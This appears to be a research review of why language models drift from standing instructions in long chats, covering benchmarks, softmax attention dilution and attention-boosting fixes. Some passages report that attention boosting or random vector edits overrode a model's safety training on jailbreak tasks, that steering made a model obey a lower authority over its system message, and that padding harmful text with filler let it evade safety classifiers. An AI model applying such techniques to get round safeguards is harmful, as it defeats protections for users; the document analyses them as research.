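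A model's earlier replies can help or harm its later ones. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long Chinese conversations, compared histories with and without the assistant's replies. Keeping the replies helped models remember constraints that the user had mentioned in passing, such as owning a cat, which rules out recommending lilies many turns later. Removing them helped when a value such as a price had changed several times, because models carried over fewer errors from their earlier answers. Researchers could measure how much this matters for standing rules by running the same 50-turn conversations twice, once with each model's own replies and once with fixed replies that follow the constraint.

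The way Xu and colleagues selected conversations may hide some effect of length. They kept a conversation only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied all its constraints in at least one of eight attempts. If length makes constraints harder to satisfy, this filter removes more of the long conversations and leaves those in which length mattered least. The final benchmark wouldn't show this loss because it contains about the same number of conversations at each length. The filter could also explain why individual constraints got no harder to satisfy as their number grew, whereas Vasileva's formula gives a drop in adherence from 72% with one constraint to 61% with three. Vasileva excluded prompts with incompatible constraints but didn't require any model to have solved the rest.

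Canaverde and colleagues dropped the oldest text when a conversation outgrew a model's context window, so some models may no longer have received a constraint from turn 1. They point out that this shouldn't affect the conversations with random changes, where every active constraint is at most 15 turns old. Accuracy in those conversations still fell by 27% on average, though this could partly be because constraints can accumulate in them. The conversations with regular replacements are better evidence of the effect of more turns, since they have one constraint at a time and it is never more than ten turns old.

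Together, these experiments show a more specific decline than the headline figures suggest. Adherence to a single constraint can fall within ten turns when models write their own replies, and it recovers when the user states a new constraint. The size of the fall varies greatly between models.

### Which models the scores describe

Scoring whole conversations also multiplies success rates, this time across turns. A model that follows a rule in 98% of its replies, with independent failures, would get through 50 replies without a mistake only 36% of the time, even though its adherence never declines. In *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026), where models revise a user interface over five turns, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 74.9% of turns but completed all five in only 37.3% of tasks, which is still well above the 23.4% that independent failures would give. The table below therefore shows what each test counts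 as success.

| Test | Turns | Constraints or requirements | Best model | Its result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasileva | 1 | 1–12 | GPT-5.5 | Follows all constraints in 64.2% of prompts |
| Xu and colleagues, format constraints | 4–10 | 1–3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Follows all constraints in 48.4% of final replies |
| Zhu and Yuan | 3–12 | 1 | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Follows the constraint and does the task in 100% of scored replies |
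| Canaverde and colleagues, random changes | 50 | Varies | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Stays above 70% accuracy throughout |
| Ye and colleagues | 12–76 | 3–176 | GPT-5.5 | Meets every requirement in 41.1% of final replies |

Rankings don't carry over well from one test to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best of 14 models in one row but was the worst of seven in Zhu and Yuan's test. Rankings also depend on the settings used. Xu and colleagues let the commercial models reason before answering but turned reasoning off for most open-weight ones. When they turned it on for Qwen3.5 27B, its pass rate rose from 22.3% to 37.6%, above Claude Opus 4.6's.

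The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in these tests are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a generation behind the companies' models of late 2026. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, by having them continue real conversations, but it checks for undesirable behavior such as flattery, not for adherence to users' constraints. Grok 4.7 did best, failing 20.1% of the checks. A model fails a check if it gives a single bad reply anywhere in the conversation.

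Newer models may well follow constraints better. In Vasileva's test, full compliance rose from 18.8% with GPT-5.2 to 64.2% with GPT-5.5, and from 31.6% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 49.6% with Opus 4.7. But Claude Sonnet barely improved on Xu and colleagues' format constraints, going from 25.6% in version 4.5 to 26.2% in version 4.6.

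## Whether softmax attention must lose an instruction as the context grows

The strongest argument for an architectural limit is a proof that, in a model with fixed weights and ordinary softmax attention, the attention weight on every token approaches zero as the context grows. The proof is correct, but a model could still retain an instruction at any context length in use today, because some heads can keep their attention concentrated on a few tokens over very long contexts, and an instruction can affect a reply without getting much direct attention.

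### The argument for a limit

The argument runs as follows:

1. A head's attention weights add up to 1.
2. The scores behind the weights stay between two fixed limits, however long the text is.
3. As the number of tokens n grows, the weight on each token therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n.
4. A token with almost no weight has almost no influence.
5. An instruction near the beginning therefore stops affecting the replies once the context is long enough.

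Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that the weights shrink in this way. Suppose every score lies between m and M, and call the difference δ. In the softmax formula for a token's weight, the top of the fraction is at most e^M and the bottom is at least n × e^m, so the weight is at most e^δ/n. Swapping the two limits gives a floor:

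e^−δ / n ≤ weight ≤ e^δ / n

This is the dispersion lemma. (The full version also divides every score by a constant, the temperature.)

Their main theorem explains why the scores have fixed limits. A model has a finite vocabulary, so the vectors that enter it come from a finite set. Feedforward parts are continuous functions, so they map one limited region into another. Attention takes weighted averages, which can't go outside the range of the values they average. The queries and keys in every layer therefore stay within limits that don't depend on n, and so do their scores.

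This reasoning holds the weights fixed while the text grows. For any particular length, a model of the same design with larger query and key matrices could have a larger δ and keep its attention sharp. The theorem therefore limits the length each set of weights can handle, but it doesn't set a strict limit for the architecture. Training may not find suitable weights, and Veličković and colleagues warn that very large weights encourage overfitting and can give the wrong token the highest score.

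### The gap a token needs

If one token's score is higher than all the others by D, and the others are equal, its weight is

e^D / (e^D + n − 1)

The attention weight in Chiang and Cholak's hand-built transformer for the FIRST task follows the same formula, with c in place of D. To keep half of the attention, a token needs D = ln(n − 1), which is about 6.9 at 1,000 tokens and 13.8 at a million.

| Gap D | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
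|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 13.8 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

If the gap between an instruction's attention score and the scores of other tokens stays fixed, the instruction's share of attention falls toward zero as the context grows. But the gap needed to maintain that share grows only with the logarithm of the context length, so a context ten times longer adds 2.3 to it. Instructions also usually have more than one token. If 20 tokens share the high score, a gap of 10.8 is enough for them to keep half the attention in a context of a million tokens.

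The formula can be accurate when the gap is fixed. In *Topology Hub Optimal Transport* (2026), one version of the network distributes part of its attention through a softmax with a fixed scale. At 128 tokens, the relevant tokens got 99.2% of that part. If every added token is filler, the ratio of relevant to irrelevant weight should be inversely proportional to length, which predicts shares of 66% at 8,192 tokens and 5.7% at 262,144. The measured shares were 67.3% and 6.6%. Accuracy fell from 98.3% at 128 tokens to 84.0% at 8,192 and 3.5% at 262,144.

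In a chat, the gap varies, since some of the new text may compete strongly with the instruction and some hardly at all. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) shows that, with rotary encoding, which of two tokens a head attends to more can even reverse with distance.

### Whether the limit matters at lengths in use

Whether attention must lose an instruction depends on the head. Veličković and colleagues gave a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's Gemma models and measured δ in their heads. The average was 5.69 in the 2B model and 5.82 in the 7B model. At that length, a head with a δ of 5.69 can put at most 7% of its attention on one token, so the limit already matters for typical heads. But the highest values were 14.78 in the 2B model and 32.74 in the 7B model. A head with a δ of 14.78 could keep half its attention on one token in a context of up to about 2.6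 million tokens, and one with a δ of 32.74 could do so past 100 trillion.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) found even larger values of δ in Pythia-160m, a small open model. The median δ was about 2 before training and 17 to 18 in the first three layers afterwards. With a δ of 17, the ceiling e^δ/n stays above 1, so it rules out no attention weight, until the context reaches 24 million tokens, far more than the 2,048 that fit in Pythia's context window.

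A large δ allows sharp attention but doesn't show that a head directs it at the instruction. Many trained heads put a lot of weight on the first token, which contributes little information (an attention sink). That raises δ without increasing attention to a rule given at turn 2. But training can change how much attention goes to the sinks. In *FocuSFT* (2026), the content of the context got 13.5% of the attention after standard long-context fine-tuning and 41.4% after a modified version.

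The lemma does not apply to heads with a sliding window, like most of those in Gemma 3, because the number of tokens they can attend to stops growing. But an old instruction is outside their window, so they cannot attend to it directly.

Veličković and colleagues trained a network with a single attention head to report the class of the highest-valued item in a set of up to 16. As the sets grew, attention spread out and accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, close to the 10% expected from guessing. But a larger random set also contains more items nearly as high as the highest, so the gap between the highest value and the next ones shrinks. Filler, such as text about suppliers, needn't compete so closely with a rule about bullet points.

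Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to find the document that answers a query, with 256 documents in each training context. As they increased the number of documents at test time from 500 to 10,000 (about a million tokens), accuracy on one dataset fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. In the layer where the model selects its answer, the correct document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01.

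The number of documents grew 20-fold, but the right document's contribution relative to all the others fell about 350-fold, so crowding alone doesn't account for the fall. The right document's own score had also dropped. Documents can't attend to one another in this model, so adding more shouldn't change the right document's keys. The lower score therefore probably came from the query, which the model builds in earlier layers that also attend to the crowded context. Dilution in one layer can thus reduce the gap in the next, an effect that the formula with a fixed D leaves out.

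### Later tokens can carry the instruction forward

The tokens just after the instruction attend to it while the context is still short, so their vectors contain information from it. Later tokens can get the instruction by attending to those vectors, whereas the argument for a limit assumes they have to get it from the instruction's own tokens. By turn 16, thousands of tokens might carry some trace of "no bullet points", and their number grows with the conversation.

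Veličković and colleagues extend their result to deep GPT-style transformers by placing the decisive item at the end of the input, where only the last token can attend to it. An instruction at turn 1 is the opposite case, because every later token can attend to it.

Xiang proved a bound that includes this relay. The proof compares two prompts of at most P tokens, each followed by the same t tokens of text, and asks how different the model's final vectors can still be. In a model with L layers, the difference is at most a constant times

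P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

The logarithm comes from the relay. In a model with perfectly even attention, the prompt's share of the token at position j is about P/j after one layer. In the second layer, the token at position t averages these shares over all earlier tokens, which gives about P × ln t / t. At 10,000 tokens, ln t is 9.2, so the relay makes the prompt's influence roughly nine times as large. Each further layer can add another factor of ln t, but t eventually outgrows these factors, so the prompt's influence still shrinks.

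So the relay can greatly extend the limit on length but doesn't remove it. For a 32-layer model at 10,000 tokens, the expression above is about 10⁴⁶ × P, which rules nothing out. Xiang accepts that the bound is uninformative for trained networks at the lengths measured.

The decline Xiang measured was slower than 1/t. In trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, the difference between the two runs shrank roughly as t^−0.55 to t^−0.7 beyond the first layers, so text ten times longer reduced the prompt's trace by a factor of 3.5 to 5. In untrained networks of the same designs, the difference shrank more slowly, at about t^−0.2 to t^−0.5. In untrained Pythia-160m, the relay supplied 73% to 97% of the difference that remained late in the text in every layer after the first. Training weakened the relay within about a billion tokens. The rate at which the prompt's trace fades in these models is therefore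 partly a result of training. The largest model tested had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the texts were at most 2,048 tokens long.

Xiang's bound also holds the text fixed, but in a real chat the instruction can affect later replies through the earlier ones it shaped. Xiang tested this by letting models write freely from different prompts, then training a classifier to identify the prompt from a later passage. After 512 tokens, the classifier could identify the prompt's language 81% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but it could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre.

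This suggests that dilution is a bigger risk for some instructions than for others. A model told to "Answer in French" could keep doing so with little attention to the original rule, because every sentence of its earlier replies is in French. A model told to "Put any comparison in a table" has no earlier examples to follow until the user asks for a comparison, perhaps at turn 16. "No bullet points" is somewhere in between, because the earlier replies follow the rule, but plain paragraphs are common even without it.

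### Whether a low weight means little influence

Chiang and Cholak's transformer for FIRST favors the right answer even when its attention to the deciding symbol is tiny, because no other signal opposes it. Veličković and colleagues' argument that small attention weights guarantee errors relies on the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which can't distinguish a small enough weight from zero. The context has to be much longer for a weight to reach that point than for it to become small.

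Attention weights are also a poor measure of influence in trained models. Xiang found that the weights predicted how fast the prompt's trace faded only during a brief period early in training. Before then, they didn't capture the relay, and afterwards attention sinks dominated them. When Xiang adjusted each head of the trained model so that its attention to the prompt didn't fade, the prompt's influence grew with context length instead of staying level.

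Dilution still had an effect in these models. Xiang raised the scores of the prompt's tokens in Pythia-160m by the logarithm of the ratio of context length to prompt length, which would exactly cancel dilution if attention were even. In the last layer measured, the decay slowed from t^−0.65 to t^−0.25. A control that applied the same boost to a stretch of text just after the prompt slowed the decay only to t^−0.53. Boosting the prompt also made the model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 16%, compared with 10% for the control. This is good evidence that dilution causes the trace to fade, but it doesn't show that the model breaks instructions as a result.

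### Designs that keep attention sharp

Since the gap a token needs grows with ln n, one remedy is the one Chiang and Cholak used on FIRST, multiplying every score by a factor that grows at the same rate. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) uses the factor s × ln n, where s is a number that the model learns. A token whose unscaled score is Δ above the rest then gets the weight

n^(sΔ) / (n^(sΔ) + n − 1)

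If sΔ is greater than 1, the weight rises toward 1 as the context grows. With s = 0.43 and Δ = 3, it rises from 0.88 at 1,000 tokens to 0.98 at a million. With Δ = 2, it falls from 0.28 to 0.13 over the same range, but ordinary softmax would give 0.007 and 0.000007. The dispersion lemma doesn't apply because the scores no longer have fixed limits.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, worked out how fast the factor should grow. In their simplified attention layer, too small a multiple of ln n makes all the tokens' vectors more alike, and too large a multiple makes each token attend only to itself. According to *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026), the same rate of growth keeps attention on a constant number of tokens, which still depend on content. Some developers already scale attention with context length, and Chen,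 Lin and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen and YaRN, a method for extending context windows, as examples. Their own experiments use random vectors and a single attention layer, so they don't test language.

Another remedy replaces softmax with entmax, which gives a weight of exactly zero to any token whose score is below a threshold. The threshold is set from all the scores so that the weights add up to 1. In the simplest version, each weight is the score minus the threshold, or zero if that is negative. Suppose an instruction token scores 3 and every other token scores 1.5. The threshold is then 2, and the instruction gets all the attention whether there are ten other tokens or ten million. If the others score 2.5, they get some weight, but the instruction's weight never falls below 0.5. The risk is that an instruction scoring below the threshold gets no attention.

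*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) combined entmax with a scale that each head adjusts to the length and content of the text. A model trained this way on sequences of 64 tokens reached 95.3% accuracy on a recall task with sequences of 65,000 tokens. These designs show that dispersion is a property of softmax with a fixed scale, not of transformers in general.

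Most tests of such designs measure how well a model finds or uses information in a long text. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that Scalable-Softmax helped models find a hidden passkey under almost all the positional encodings it tested, and *DySCO* (2026) tests length-dependent scaling on long-context reasoning. Gollapudi and colleagues found that Scalable-Softmax raised the share of correct answers from 0.2% to about 17% when there were 10,000 documents. They got 18.8% by letting later layers attend only to the 256 most promising documents. With Scalable-Softmax, the right document still received only 1.9% of the attention in the layer they examined, another sign that a small weight can matter.

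Sharper attention can help even if the sharpening doesn't grow with context length. *Learning to Focus* (2025) made attention sharper by a constant amount and reported gains in five of six families of long-context tasks.

### A test on a standing instruction

Xiang tested a length-dependent change on instruction following. The system prompt told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer only in French, and the user then asked in English for successive chapters of a story over eight turns. Without any change, the model answered in French throughout 78% of the conversations. Xiang then raised the attention scores of the system prompt's tokens, either by an amount that grew with the logarithm of the context length or by a constant equal to the average of that amount.

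| Boost to the system prompt | Conversations entirely in French |
|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Growing with length, weaker | 84% |
| Constant, same average | 84% |
| Growing with length, stronger | 91% |
| Constant, same average | 88% |

With 32 conversations in each condition, the difference between 91% and 88% is a single conversation. Xiang concludes that the extra attention helped but that increasing it with length didn't help further. In a separate test, where the model wrote a single long reply, the boost had the side effect of raising the share of replies whose second half discussed the instruction itself from 19% to between 56% and 69%.

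However, the comparison couldn't have shown much about the effect of increasing the boost with context length. The stronger boost was a quarter of the logarithm of that length, so even if the context became 20 times longer over the eight turns, the boost would have grown by only 0.75. Growth might matter more in a conversation of a million tokens.

Xiang's method also requires someone to mark the instruction in advance. Scalable-Softmax and entmax instead concentrate attention on the tokens a head already scores highest. At turn 16, those tokens may belong to the request for a long report, and sharper attention could then make the model less likely to follow the old rule about bullet points.

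## Whether making a model attend to an instruction makes it obey

The idea that models drift from their instructions because their attention to them decays comes largely from Li and colleagues, who saw a model's attention to its system prompt fall during a conversation and improved adherence by raising it. Later methods that raise attention also improve adherence, even on single prompts, where there is no earlier conversation to reduce it. Raising attention is therefore an effective way to control a model, but these gains don't show that losing attention causes the drift.

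### Two chatbots in conversation

To measure drift without human judges, Li and colleagues had two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One prompt might ask for replies in French and the other for very joyful ones. Afterwards, they went back to each round, replaced the first chatbot's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and had the second chatbot answer it. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French. The test answers never entered the conversation, so testing one round couldn't affect the next.

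The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember. In 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt. GPT-3.5 followed its prompt more consistently, but its adherence still fell by 10%.

The second chatbot also began to follow the first one's system prompt. It had seen only the messages written under that prompt, not the prompt itself, so it was probably imitating them. Falling attention to its own prompt could make imitation more likely, but the other chatbot's messages must also have contributed. Li and colleagues ran further conversations in which the first chatbot had no system prompt, and concluded that its prompt wasn't the source of the drift.

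### What happened to the attention

The researchers then added up the attention weights on all the system prompt's tokens as a model wrote its replies in 12 conversations. This total stayed nearly level within each reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next.

If attention were spread evenly, the system prompt's share would instead fall with every token. A 100-token system prompt would get 25% of the total at token 400 and about 17% at token 600, whether or not a new message had arrived in between. Xiang nevertheless describes the decay as a geometric consequence of a growing context, not of any pattern in the dialogue, which is hard to reconcile with a level share during a reply. The attention head may attend mostly to certain tokens in each message, so that a new message adds strong competitors for attention and a longer reply adds few.

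This evidence is also narrow. The plot shows one of LLaMA2-7B's 1,024 attention heads, whereas the drift results come from the 70B chat model. Li and colleagues acknowledge having shown only that drift and attention decay occur together.

They offer a geometric explanation for the steps. The vectors inside neural networks tend to point in similar directions, within a narrow cone. For a simplified transformer without feedforward layers, they prove that if the system prompt's vectors lie in such a cone, the vectors of the tokens the model writes stay in nearly the same cone. A user's messages can add vectors that point elsewhere and widen it. If the system prompt's share of attention falls as the cone widens, that share should drop with each new user message and stay level during the model's reply, as it did in the plot.

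The cone model treats the user's tokens as random directions, although real messages aren't random. Under that assumption, the cone will almost certainly have filled the whole space after a little over 4D tokens, where D is the length of the language model's vectors. For LLaMA2-70B, D is 8,192, so this takes about 33,000 tokens, eight times its context window. The cone widens well before that point, so the cone model could still be right about the early drops. But it compares only the sizes of the cones, not where most tokens lie within them, and it doesn't address whether the language model obeys.

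### Giving the system prompt a larger share

To counter the decay, Li and colleagues designed split-softmax, which changes the attention weights after the model has computed them. If the system prompt's tokens have a combined share π, the method replaces it with

π′ = πᵏ

where k is between 0 and 1, and smaller values have a stronger effect. It multiplies each weight on the system prompt by πᵏ/π and every other weight by (1 − πᵏ)/(1 − π), so the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.20. Each token of the system prompt then gets five times its former weight, and every other token keeps about 83% of its own.

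At the same setting, if attention to the prompt would otherwise fall from 0.25 to 0.04 over a conversation, split-softmax would make it fall from 0.50 to 0.20 instead. The decline is proportionally smaller, but the prompt also gets more attention than it would without split-softmax, even in the first round.

The researchers compared split-softmax with two other methods. One repeats the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, classifier-free guidance, runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Because all three methods can damage a model's other abilities, the researchers also tested the model at the fourth turn with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With each method, stronger settings improved adherence and lowered MMLU accuracy. For the same loss on MMLU, adherence was at least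 as good with split-softmax as with the other two. Repeating the prompt could match split-softmax over part of the range, but used more of the context window. The tests used only five system prompts, combined into 20 ordered pairs.

The results for individual rounds don't fit the attention-decay explanation well. With a similar drop in MMLU score, split-softmax did better than repetition early in the conversation and worse later. If split-softmax worked by restoring lost attention, its advantage should have been largest late in the conversation, when attention had decayed most. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because repetition keeps adding copies of the prompt and so gets stronger over time. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but not in longer conversations.

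### What Li and colleagues blamed

Li and colleagues conclude that drift is "fundamentally" caused by a mismatch between training and use. Developers train models to continue text or to give one good reply, then deploy them in open-ended conversations. Later papers, however, usually cite this work for attention decay. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) keeps the original caution by calling decay a hypothesized contributing mechanism, but Xiang writes that Li and colleagues attribute the drift to it.

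Both explanations could be true, since training affects how a model distributes its attention. Li and colleagues compared LLaMA2-7B with its chat version, which Meta had trained further on human feedback. The chat version gave the system prompt a larger share of its attention, though that share still declined over the conversation. They take the larger share as evidence that such training reduces drift, but the comparison measured attention, not adherence.

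### Gains where nothing had decayed

Two later methods increase attention to any text that a user or developer marks as an instruction. SpotLight (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025, *Spotlight Your Instructions*) sets a minimum share of attention for the marked text, usually 10%. Whenever a head gives the text less than this, SpotLight adds log(minimum share / current share) to the attention scores of the marked tokens. InstABoost (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025, *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*) adds the same constant B to those scores in every head and layer, however much attention the instruction already gets. This multiplies the marked tokens' weights by e^B before the softmax rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

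The table shows what each method does to a large and a small share.

| Method and setting | A share of 0.25 becomes | A share of 0.04 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Split-softmax, k = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| SpotLight, target 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.094 |
| InstABoost, e^B = 5 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

Of the three methods, SpotLight is the closest to a repair, because it doesn't change the share of attention an instruction gets if that share is already sufficient. Yet it also improved results on IFEval, a set of 541 single prompts with no earlier conversation in which attention could have decayed. Each prompt contains one to three checkable instructions. Across seven models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, the average proportion of prompts in which the model followed every instruction rose from 43% to 51%. The models may have been giving these instructions too little attention from the start, or extra attention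 may help even when a model is already attending enough.

Venkateswaran and Contractor also built 300 conversations with five user messages and five instructions each. Accuracy fell by 18.2% on average without SpotLight and by 9.3% with it, and in the last turn it was 25.7% higher with SpotLight. If all three percentages are relative changes, accuracy with SpotLight must have been about 13% higher in the first turn, so roughly half of the final advantage existed before accuracy began to fall. If the first two are percentage points, the early lead was smaller. Repeating the instructions at every turn, without SpotLight, reduced the fall from about 20% to about 5%, although this comparison may cover fewer models.

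InstABoost's main tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and placed an instruction directly before a question. The 15 tasks included expressing an emotion, playing an AI with a certain personality, and answering factual questions. In the jailbreak tasks, the instruction was meant to make the model answer requests it had been trained to refuse.

| Type of task | Instruction alone | With SpotLight | With InstABoost |
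|---|---|---|---|
| AI personality | 86.0% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
| Emotion | 69.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Jailbreak | 0% | 2.5% | 59.4% |
| Question answering | 62.5% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Avoiding toxic language | 64.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

The jailbreak result is the clearest sign that adding attention can improve results even when attention wasn't too low. The model failed these tasks because of its safety training, and a strong enough boost overcame that training. Random changes to the model's internal vectors worked even better, succeeding 82.5% of the time, although a lack of random changes clearly hadn't caused the failures.

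Both methods also require someone to mark the important text, and the choice of what to mark can give the model information. In one of SpotLight's tests, each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the relevant facts. Marking those two improved the answers by about 10% on average, but it also identified which paragraphs were relevant. Marking a standing rule could similarly indicate that the rule still applies. A closing reminder from the user would do the same without any adjustment to attention.

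### A logical account of why boosting works

Guardieiro and colleagues explain the gains with a simplified model in which attention selects rules of the form "if this is true, add that". The instruction supplies some of the rules that apply at a given moment, and the rest of the context supplies others. If m instruction rules and k competing rules apply, boosting the instruction's scores by B means that competing text must push harder to override it, by a factor of about

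(m × e^B + k) / (m + k)

Suppose one instruction rule competes with nine other rules. Without a boost, it has a tenth of the influence. A boost of e^B = 5 raises its share to 5/14, or 36%, and the competing text has to be 1.4 times as strong as before. If five instruction rules compete with five others, the same boost means the competing text has to be three times as strong.

The same formula explains why too large a boost can make a model ignore the user's question. Some of the competing rules come from that question, and the boost stops them from having any effect. In one test, a model was instructed to sound sad and asked how to define art. With SpotLight's target set to 0.4, it expressed sadness but ignored the question. With InstABoost, the model's answers stayed relevant even at high settings.

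To test this account, Guardieiro and colleagues used a small model trained on logic problems and added text designed to disrupt its reasoning. With a larger boost, they had to repeat the disruptive text more often before the model failed. Accuracy on undisturbed problems fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%.

On this account, a model can break an instruction without attending to it any less. The account also assumes that the model gives almost no attention to rules that don't apply, so no amount of harmless filler can weaken an instruction. A long chat would weaken it only by adding competing rules, such as a request for a detailed report or earlier replies full of bullet points.

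Competition also explains the results in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models short prompts in which the system message and the user made conflicting requests, such as answering in English and answering in French. In one version of the test, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message only 6.8% of the time. The researchers found the attention heads where the user's instruction contributed more than the system message's to the first word of the reply. When they enlarged the system message's value vectors in those heads and shrank the user's, the model followed the system message 83.5% of the time.

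Enlarging the values has much the same effect on a head's output as raising the attention weights. But the edit can favor either of two conflicting instructions, regardless of why the model was following the other. When one request came from a higher authority, such as a CEO, and another from a lower one, such as an intern, the researchers could push the model toward the lower one. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of following the higher authority then fell from 42.1% to 14.9%.

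### Harmful passages in long inputs

The best evidence that dilution causes failures comes from a different task. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 safety classifiers, models that label text as safe or unsafe. They hid harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The share of harmful inputs that the classifiers caught fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. When the researchers filled the same lengths with copies of the harmful passage, the share fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the passage becoming a smaller part of the input rather than from length itself.

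In the six classifiers they examined more closely, attention to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5. They then picked out the 5% of heads that most consistently favored the passage over the filler and multiplied the attention those heads gave to the passage.

| Change | Effect on the share of harmful inputs caught |
|---|---|
| Attention doubled in the selected heads | +1.5 points |
| Attention multiplied by 4 | +3.8 points |
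| Attention multiplied by 8 | +6.4 points |
| The same changes in randomly chosen heads | −0.3 to −0.1 points |
| All filler removed | +22.5 points |

The random heads are a good control because they show that not every increase in attention helps. But even the eightfold increase recovered less than a third as much as removing the filler did. Changing more heads might have recovered more, or the filler may also do harm in other ways.

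A fix for dilution should help most where dilution is greatest, and one of the paper's other methods fits this pattern. It splits a long input into chunks and labels the whole input unsafe if it finds any chunk unsafe. At 256 words it scored 85.0, against 82.7 for the unmodified classifiers, and at 32,768 words it scored 79.4, against 40.2. These scores also penalize false alarms. Chen and colleagues also raised scores by an average of 12.6 points over five sets of tests by sharpening attention in the selected heads, without telling the model where the harmful passage was.

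These results may not carry over to standing instructions. A classifier has to find a harmful passage once, and the filler gives it no reason to ignore that passage. In a chat, the model may easily find the instruction "no bullet points" and still write bullets because the user has asked for a long comparison.

### More attention without better results

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they suspected of helping models carry context forward. At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, got worse in LLaMA-3.2-3B, and improved at short distances but worsened at longer ones in OPT-1.3B. They conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does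 without causing it.

This is weak evidence about instructions. The researchers increased attention to function words rather than rules, in small models without assistant training. They tested distances of up to about 100 tokens but checked that attention had moved at only one distance, five tokens. The LLaMA results come from two runs per model.

They also argue that how fast attention fades doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their main comparison suggests the opposite. Attention faded less in OPT-1.3B than in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and OPT-1.3B retrieved the right name more often (84.0% of trials against 58.5% at a distance of 80 tokens). Both models improved as the distance grew, which supports their view better, although the facts were also further apart in those trials.

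Another of their results might help explain why repeating an instruction works. Adding commas at natural breaks in a sentence harmed predictions less than adding random words, and in LLaMA-3.2-3B it improved the target word's rank. Dangal and Shakya suggest that a new token helps because the model computes a new vector for it from the text so far, whereas extra attention to an old token only makes more use of an existing vector. A repeated instruction also gets new vectors, and these could combine the rule with the current request, which the original instruction's vectors can't do. Nobody has tested this explanation on repeated instructions.

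### Removing text instead of adding attention

An instruction's share of attention can also rise because the model receives less other text. The role-aware attention of Hong and colleagues works mainly this way, despite its name. Their system keeps standing instructions in their own block and selects from or compresses the rest of the history. *Rhea* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, blamed a "structural flaw" in how multi-turn systems model their context. The newer version says only that the way software builds the context contributes to the problem.

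On the instruction task, a Mistral 7B model scored 5.76 with the full history and 8.18 with the complete system. A version that kept all the model's earlier replies scored 6.63, and one that discarded them all scored 7.89. Most of the improvement from selecting which replies to keep could therefore come from removing replies. Removing them leaves fewer tokens to draw attention away from the instruction, but it also removes any replies that broke the instruction. The result therefore fits both dilution and copying.

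Removing text avoids some of the drawbacks of changing attention directly. SpotLight made Llama 3.1 8B about a third slower on IFEval, and models refused more harmless requests at higher attention targets. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) points out that SpotLight effectively doubles the number of softmax operations. Hong and colleagues' text-removal system was nearly three times as fast as the unmodified model in very long conversations. Its main risk is failing to recognize an instruction, and it missed about one in ten in a test of this step.

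### Matching the boost to the loss

A more direct test of attention decay would restore the instruction's earlier share of attention. Suppose a model gives "no bullet points" 10% of its attention at turn 2 and 4% at turn 16. Multiplying the instruction's weights by about 2.7 before the softmax rescales them would bring its share at turn 16 back to 10%. Multiplying them by 0.375 at turn 2 would reduce its share to 4%. The researchers would ask for the same supplier report at both turns, so that the request was equally likely to prompt bullet points.

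If lost attention is the whole cause, the first change should lower the rate of bullet points at turn 16 to its usual level at turn 2, and the second should raise the rate at turn 2 to its usual level at turn 16. The researchers should also raise the share at turn 2 above 10%. If adherence improves there as much as it did at turn 16, extra attention helps in general, and the improvement at turn 16 is weak evidence about the cause of decay.

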